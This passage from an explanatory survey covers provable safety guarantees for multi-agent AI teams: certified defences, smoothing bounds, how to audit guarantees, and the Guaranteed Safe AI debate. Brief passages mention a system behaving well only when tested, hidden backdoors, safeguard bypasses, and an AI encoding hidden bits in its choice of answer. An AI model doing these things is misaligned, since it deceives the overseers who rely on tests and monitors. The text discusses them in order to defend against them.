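where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions, and Λ a logarithmic factor. D is the response gap, which measures how much more damage the traitors could have done than they did. It is zero if they always do their worst, and the average shortfall then tends to zero. Traitors who hold back make D large, and the planner cannot observe it.

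The first term is also large. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the total shortfall cannot exceed HK, but with ten steps, ten states and four joint actions, the first term falls below HK only after about 84 billion episodes. In every episode, the algorithm must also solve a planning problem for which no efficient method is known.

### Voting over subsets of messages

A compromised teammate that can only send false messages is easier to contain, because the receiving agent can compare messages from different senders. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, present what they describe as the first certified defence against such attacks. The defence covers attackers that arbitrarily rewrite fewer than half of the messages an agent receives at each step.

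During training, the policy sees only k randomly chosen messages at a time. After deployment, the program runs the policy on every subset of k messages and combines the recommended actions. It takes the most frequent action if the actions are discrete, and the median if they are numbers such as a speed.

Suppose a robot receives ten messages, two of them corrupted. Of the 45 possible pairs of messages, 8 × 7/2 = 28 contain only clean messages, which is a majority. With subsets of three, only 56 of 120 are clean, which is less than half.

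| Messages per subset | Clean subsets, 1 corrupted | 2 corrupted | 3 corrupted | 4 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 | 36 of 45 | 28 of 45 | 21 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| 3 | 84 of 120 | 56 of 120 | 35 of 120 | 20 of 120 |

Smaller subsets tolerate more corruption but give the policy less information. An agent that ignored all messages would be immune to false ones but would learn nothing from its teammates.

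If the clean subsets form a majority, the median always lies within the range of their recommendations. For example, if all 28 clean subsets recommend a speed between 0.8 and 1 metre per second, the other 17 cannot move the median outside that range. Sun and colleagues argue that actions within the range are relatively safe in many practical problems, since a speed between two safe speeds is usually safe.

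This fails when the safe actions lie on either side of a dangerous one. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, and 14 clean subsets produce the action −1 (steer left) while the other 14 produce +1 (steer right). If the 17 corrupted subsets all produce 0, the median is 0, and the robot drives into the obstacle. The certificate still holds, because 0 lies between −1 and +1.

For discrete actions, the winning action needs at least 18 of the 45 votes, one more than the number of subsets with a corrupted message, so at least one clean subset must have voted for it. The program can check the vote count at every step without knowing which messages are corrupted. However, one clean vote is weak support for an action. If the clean subsets cast 14 votes for braking, 13 for swerving and 1 for accelerating, 17 corrupted votes can make accelerating the winner.

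If the condition holds at every step, the total reward is at least the lowest total the policy could get by acting on one clean subset at each step. An auditor could turn this into a bound on harm by letting an adversary choose the clean subset at each step in a model of the environment and computing the highest probability of harm. For numerical actions, the reward guarantee is weaker and depends on how smoothly the environment responds to a change in action.

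With many senders, the program may be able to try only some of the subsets, and the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. In the example, if the program draws one subset of two messages per step, that subset is clean 62% of the time. The probability that every subset it draws over ten steps is clean is less than 1%.

In experiments with nine or ten agents and subsets of two, policies with the defence earned similar rewards with one or two corrupted messages as they did without an attack. Policies without the defence sometimes did worse under attack than an agent that received no messages. Training against simulated attackers did not help, because it did not prepare the agents for arbitrary changes to several messages.

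The certificate assumes that, apart from sending corrupted messages, senders behave as they did in training, so it doesn't cover a robot that lies about its position and also drives into its teammates. The limit on corrupted messages also has to cover false identities, since an attacker who can register six extra senders could outvote the rest.

### Smoothing observations

An attacker who alters a sensor slightly at every step leaves no clean copy to compare with. A technique called randomised smoothing deals with this by adding noise of its own. The program makes many copies of the observation, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the policy on all of them and picks the most frequent action. If that action has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, it stays the most frequent after any shift of the observation by less than

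R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. R is the certified radius. Suppose σ is 0.2 metres and the robot brakes in 90% of noisy copies. The radius is then 0.2 × 1.28, or about 26 centimetres, so an attacker who shifts the measured position of the cart by 25 centimetres cannot stop the robot from braking. Whether braking is safe is a separate question.

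The program has to estimate p from a sample, which limits the radius. Even if the robot brakes in all of 1,000 copies, one can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 49 centimetres.

To guarantee that an attack changes nothing during a whole run, the program has to certify every action of every agent. The radius for the run is the smallest radius certified for any of these actions, so it can only shrink as the run gets longer or the team gets larger. If one robot is undecided for one step, with p = 0.52, the radius for the whole run falls to 1 centimetre.

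It is often more useful to bound the probability of harm directly. Let each agent add fresh noise to its observation at every step and act on the result. If q is the probability of harm without an attack, then

Pr(harm) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ )

where B is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts over all steps and agents. Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proved a bound of this kind for single agents in 2022, and it extends to a team if one treats all the agents' observations as one long list of numbers. If the attacker shifts the observations of m agents by up to r in each of T steps, B is at most r√(mT).

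The table shows the largest shift per step for which the harm probability is guaranteed to stay below 5%, assuming it is 1% without an attack and σ is 0.2 metres.

| Steps under attack | One agent attacked | Four agents attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 cm | 6.8 cm |
| 100 | 1.4 cm | 0.7 cm |
| 10,000 | 0.14 cm | 0.07 cm |

More noise would extend the guarantee to larger shifts, but it also makes the policy perform worse, and q may rise above 1% even without an attack. The guarantee also requires that the attacker cannot see the current noise before choosing the shift.

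Ronghui Mu and colleagues adapted smoothing to cooperative teams in 2023. Their method corrects for the number of agents it tests at once and uses a tree search to find a lower limit on the team's reward.

### The quadratic bound for safety-constrained teams

Zhu and colleagues also consider small shifts in observations, but they bound the added safety cost instead of the probability of harm. Their bound applies to teams that keep their expected discounted cost below a set threshold when nobody attacks. It assumes that an adversary shifts the observations of m agents by up to ε and that all the policies stay fixed.

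The proof rests on two assumptions. First, small shifts have small effects on behaviour. If an observation moves by ε, the probability of any set of that agent's actions changes by at most Lε, for some constant L. Second, if one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, the expected discounted cost from that point on changes by at most

b = c · ( p + γ/(1 − γ) )

where p is the highest probability that any joint action leads to an unsafe state in the next step, and c is a constant that limits a single agent's influence.

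The bound for one step then follows from multiplying two totals. The shifts change the probabilities of the compromised agents' joint actions by at most mLε, and a change in all m actions alters the cost by at most mb. With a factor of 2 from the definition of the distance between policies, the added cost is at most 2m²εLb. For an attack that lasts K steps, it is at most

2m²εLb · (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)

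The added loss therefore grows at most quadratically with the number of compromised agents and linearly with the size of the shift. A version of the bound for whole episodes has an extra term proportional to m³ε², which is absent from the step-by-step version even if the attack never ends.

The same assumptions imply a tighter bound. Replacing the agents' policies with their attacked versions one at a time adds at most Lεb per replacement, so all m replacements add at most mLεb. The worst-case damage therefore grows at most linearly in the number of compromised agents. The square comes from the proof technique and is not evidence that two compromised agents can do four times as much damage as one.

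Even the tighter bound can be too weak to use. Suppose each of six agents can incur a cost of at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, so the total discounted cost is at most 600. With L = 0.5, ε = 0.06, c = 1 and p = 0.1, b is 99.1. If the attack never ends, the quadratic bound on the added cost is about 595 for one compromised agent and 2,380 for two, while the tighter bound is about 297 for one and 595 for two. For the tighter bound to limit the added cost to 6 with one compromised agent, ε would have to be about 0.0012.

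The first assumption also excludes many policies. A robot that brakes whenever the measured distance is below 2 metres violates it, because a tiny shift near that threshold changes the probability of braking from 0 to 1. A policy that adds Gaussian noise to its observations always satisfies it, with L of about 0.4/σ, so the noise used for smoothing would also make this bound apply.

An adversary that controls the agents' actions outright can change their behaviour completely, so Lε in the tighter bound becomes 1. The added loss is then at most mb for each step under attack.

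### Robustness to one disturbance does not carry over to another

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on trained teams across 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids. The disturbances included random noise and learned attacks on observations or actions, as well as changes to the environment. Here "resilience" means how well a team recovers after a disturbance ends, not how well it resists colluding players.

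Teams that cooperated better also coped better with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Results for altered observations, altered actions and changed environments were largely unrelated. MADDPG, a common algorithm, held up better when actions were disturbed, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better with disturbed observations. A team's performance under small disturbances to all agents also poorly predicted its performance under a large disturbance to just one, so a designer who has tested a team with slightly noisy sensors on every robot still has to test it with one badly compromised robot.

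Choosing the best training settings for each task improved average performance under disturbance by about 35% and recovery by about 60%, without any special defence. Letting all agents share one neural network, a standard way to speed up training, often made teams less robust. The study suggests that this is because a shared policy relies on every teammate behaving the same way. Robustness sometimes kept changing after normal performance had levelled off, so a team's final version was not always its most robust.

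These figures are averages over particular attacks, so they do not bound the worst case. They do show why it matters so much what an adversary can alter. In 2023, the designers of the hidden-traitor method reported that their policies also withstood altered observations, although training had covered only altered actions. But the 2025 study, which has several of the same authors, cites that method as one whose policies remain vulnerable to altered observations.

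## How to judge a published guarantee

Suppose a supplier makes this claim about a warehouse robot: "We have proved that the probability of a collision is at most 0.02 in any run of 100 steps, whatever the other vehicles do. We also ran 3,000 tests without a collision." A buyer can audit the claim by asking, in this order:

1. Which of the three guarantees is it?
2. Which adversary strategies does it cover?
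3. How large a coalition does it allow?
4. How many identities can each agent have?
5. What counts as harm?
6. In which model does the proof hold?
7. Does the proof cover the deployed program?

The wording of the theorem settles most of the early questions, while the last two require data and access to the system.

### The form of the claim

The buyer should start with the inequality in the theorem. If it compares an agent's payoff when it is honest with its payoff when it lies, the guarantee is strategyproofness, even if the title describes it as safety. If it compares harm with and without an attack, the guarantee is an influence bound, and the buyer also needs to know the harm rate under honest behaviour. The supplier's claim limits the probability of a collision itself, so it is a harm bound.

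*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) ranks methods of assurance from 0 to 10 and counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Levels 1 to 5 are various kinds of testing. A level 6 method would cover every case if it ran forever. A level 9 method gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is never above the stated one. A paper fails this question if it proves convergence in the limit and then presents the estimate from a finite run as a bound. A sound bound can also be uninformative, which becomes clear only when someone puts in realistic numbers. For the drones' decision trees, the bound on the "probability" was 4.2.

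### The adversaries

A guarantee that is said to hold "whatever the other vehicles do" may be proved only for adversaries that have no memory, that protect their own profits, or that shift sensor readings slightly. To find such a restriction, the buyer can think of a specific attack, such as a cart that waits thirty steps before it pushes, and check whether the proof's model allows it.

Some testers use random noise in place of an adversary. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for testing policies and treats random noise as a special type of adversarial attack, because both exploit a policy's sensitivity to particular inputs. But an attacker picks the most damaging disturbance, which random noise may never produce.

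The supplier's 3,000 tests have a similar limitation. If each run has a collision probability of p, the chance of 3,000 independent runs without a collision is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The buyer can therefore be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about 0.1%. This is much lower than the proved 2%, but it applies only to the mix of adversaries that the testers sampled.

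Without the proof, these tests could not rule out a policy that an informed opponent can defeat every time. Suppose a cart can force a collision only by following one particular sequence of going and waiting over 20 steps, and the test carts choose between the two at random at each step. Each test run then has about a one in a million chance of producing that sequence, and 3,000 runs have about a 0.3% chance of revealing it, but a cart owner who knows the sequence can cause a collision in every run.

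Even without an adversary, test results are easy to overstate. If a driverless car covers a million miles without intervention, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about three per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues say the rate is probably below one per million miles, but a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of the same record. They add that the inference may fail if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

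### Coalitions and accounts

Theorems about "unilateral deviations", like those for VCG payments and the neural charging mechanism, cover only the case where one agent deviates alone. The buyer should check whether the model behind the supplier's claim lets the other vehicles coordinate their moves. If the model assumes that each vehicle acts without knowing the others' plans, the proof does not cover a joint attack.

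A hidden assumption of independence often appears as a product of probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n². For example, two sensors that each miss a cart 1% of the time would both miss it 0.01% of the time if their failures were independent. But if all the misses happen because a reflective sheet blinds both sensors, both miss the cart 1% of the time, and an adversary has good reason to look for such a sheet.

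A limit on coalition size usually applies to accounts or vehicles, not the people behind them. The charging mechanism's theorem assumes that each owner takes part only once, and a differential privacy bound for single records weakens with each record one person controls. The buyer should therefore check whether registration verifies who is behind each account, because otherwise one person can exceed the limit alone. The buyer can also convert the limit into a price. If a voting rule tolerates nine colluding accounts and each account costs £20, the guarantee holds only against adversaries who cannot spend £200 on ten accounts.

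### The definition of harm

The buyer can test the definition by listing some outcomes that anyone would call harmful and checking whether the formula counts them. Suppose the supplier defines a collision as contact at more than 1 metre per second. The model then counts no harm when a cart slowly pushes the robot into a shelf, so an adversary who cannot cause fast collisions has a reason to look for slow ones. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgments in normal situations but diverge from them under optimisation.

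The period a limit covers also matters. If the robot makes ten runs a day, a limit of 0.02 per run allows a collision probability of up to 18% per day.

Research papers often define failure by reward. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) count a test as a failure if the total reward falls below a threshold, for example two standard deviations below the policy's average. They needed a graded measure that worked in all their environments, two of which have no built-in failure event. A reward threshold is reasonable for comparing testing methods, but it would be a poor basis for a safety claim. If a policy averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold is 80, so an otherwise average run with a 15-point collision penalty scores 85 and still passes. A much worse policy that averages 40 with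 a standard deviation of 15 has a threshold of 10, and it could have the same failure rate despite far more collisions. Gross, Betten and Spieker note that a specific unsafe event can replace the reward threshold.

### Model error over time

The supplier's figure of 0.02 applies to a model of the warehouse. According to Marzari and colleagues, most verification methods assume that the environment's dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. A claim that gives no limit on the model's error fails on this question.

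Suppose the supplier does give one: for every state and joint action, the model's transition probabilities are within 0.001 of the real ones in total variation. This means that the probability of any event at the next step is off by at most 0.001. One can then imagine the model and the real warehouse running side by side, with their random events matched so that they diverge with probability at most 0.001 per step. Over 100 steps, the probability that they diverge is at most 0.10. A real collision requires either a collision in the model or a divergence, so

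Pr(real collision) ≤ 0.02 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.12

Model error now contributes five times as much to the bound as the collisions the proof allows. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula for a policy that never fails in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the policy is safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

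The supplier's total would fall to 0.03 only if the error per step were at most 0.0001. Estimating a probability near one half to within 0.001, with 95% confidence, takes almost a million observations, and estimating it to within 0.0001 takes about 96 million. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 take fewer observations, but the supplier would need data for every combination of state and joint action.

The sum of 0.12 assumes that every error increases the risk of a collision. A program can often prove a smaller bound by letting the adversary also choose the transition probabilities, anywhere within 0.001 of the estimates, and then running the usual worst-case recursion. Errors that don't affect the risk then add nothing to the bound.

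A small margin cannot make up for an action that the modeller left out. If the cart can reverse but the model only lets it go or wait, the calculation doesn't cover reversing. The omission may show up in operating logs as a move that the model doesn't allow. But an adversary may save that move for the attack, so logs without such a move don't prove that the model is complete.

### The deployed program

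The program on the robot may differ from the one in the proof. The decision trees for the drones only imitated the networks, one model-checking method replaced random policies with their most likely actions, and the tested version of the charging mechanism left out a step that its proof includes. A buyer can feed recorded observations to both versions and compare the action probabilities. Any difference means the proof may not apply, although agreement on a sample does not prove they are the same. If the certificate includes a cryptographic hash of the network's weights, the buyer can also check whether anyone has retrained the network since.

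The hardware is harder to check. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof and has no manufacturing defects or secret backdoors. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes using cryptographic authentication to link proofs to systems, but accepts that the hardware must also be trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's plan from May 2026, Ammann still describes giving outsiders good reason to trust that a proof concerns the system in question as an open challenge.

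### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee to advanced general AI. Their proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves a bound on violations. For the warehouse robot, these would be the game, the collision formula and the worst-case recursion. For more general systems, AI would help write the models and find the proofs. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people would not have to trust that AI to get the proofs right.

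Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing is not enough. Testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker can also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect, and a system could recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But this example supports theory in general more than formal proof because, as Dickson notes, structural engineers' models estimate how a bridge will behave and do not guarantee it.

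No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe, but a designer can choose to deploy only systems that come with a proof. The general result is therefore not enough to rule out guarantees for a general AI, even though such an AI could run any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that engineers routinely verify particular programs.

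### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to symbol systems, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered only programming errors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the framework moves the problem elsewhere, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough.

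*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being precise. For example, a proof can rely on a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, as long as this is true. The model has to allow for everything that could really happen, but it may also allow for things that could not.

The two sides apply this to synthetic DNA. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. The other side replies that proving a virus cannot infect humans would only require checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that none of them could help the virus get in. This is a much more manageable problem, but the test would also reject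 some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one kind of harm. It would not cover sequences inserted directly into a cell's DNA, which Dickson also mentions, because these don't need a viral protein to get in.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible actions, without assigning probabilities to them. The adversary in a harm bound is modelled in the same way. As the set grows, fewer policies satisfy the bound. If a pedestrian may run into the robot at any moment, even a robot that never moves cannot guarantee that it will avoid contact.

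Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a plan can succeed if its predictions are right about what actually happens, but a guarantee needs a model that is right about every course of events an adversary could choose. Their more convincing general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

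Both the original paper and its later defence recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup controller if observations contradict the model. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next two steps. This makes each proof easier, but model errors still add up over the run. Monitors are also slow to detect small errors. At the usual 5% significance level, a monitor needs about 80,000 observations for an 80% chance of detecting that a collision probability is 1.1% instead of 1%.

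### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that harm is difficult to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Learning the definition from human preferences may not solve the problem, because even unlimited data is often consistent with several reward functions.

Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI suggest proving narrower properties first, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens or that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach is not promising for safe chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and says it is meant for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The defence therefore holds for many specialised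 systems, but it does not cover much of what people would want a general agent to do.

The defence also addresses an AI that hides harmful information in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the choice of one can carry ten bits. The proposed remedy is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which leaves it one bit. Where that is too strict, the designer can limit the number of bits instead. This is an influence bound on information, and it is useful only if a few bits cannot do serious harm.

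### What happened to the programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this work since 2024. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA announced a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), citing unexpectedly fast progress in AI. It has cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

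Ammann, who now directs the programme, says that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building verification tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's applications now start with cybersecurity. ARIA says its belief in the original vision is unchanged, so the shift is not evidence that the method failed, but the programme has not shown that it works for general agents.

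Ammann expects that as AI automates the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is similar, but Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend their time analysing the threats directly, while Ammann wants better tools for writing and checking specifications.

### Language-model agents

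Some guarantees already involve language models, but they cover something narrower than an agent's behaviour. The two-response result of Wojtowicz and colleagues concerns what labelers can gain by misreporting during training. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a language model that translates programs between programming languages while a verifier proves each translation correct. Researchers have done this for some simple programs, and the guarantee applies to the translated program, not to the model that wrote it. Marzari and colleagues list a sound verification method for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but it covers only the robustness of single decisions and is not ready for reinforcement learning policies. None of these results limits the harm an opponent can cause over a long exchange with an agent.

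Marzari and colleagues say transformers are hard to verify because parts of the network break the piecewise-linear structure that many verifiers rely on, and because the network's behaviour depends on a history of varying length. The adversary also has many more actions to choose from than in a board game. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, it can send about 10⁴⁷⁰ different messages of 100 fragments, whereas Go has 10¹⁷² states.

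A limit on what the agent can do with its tools is easier to prove. If an agent can make payments only through a program that refuses to transfer more than £100 a day, and that program is correct, then no message to the agent can make it transfer more. The same audit still applies, because an adversary who manipulates twenty such agents can take £2,000 a day, and the limit does not cover an agent that persuades an employee to make the payment instead.
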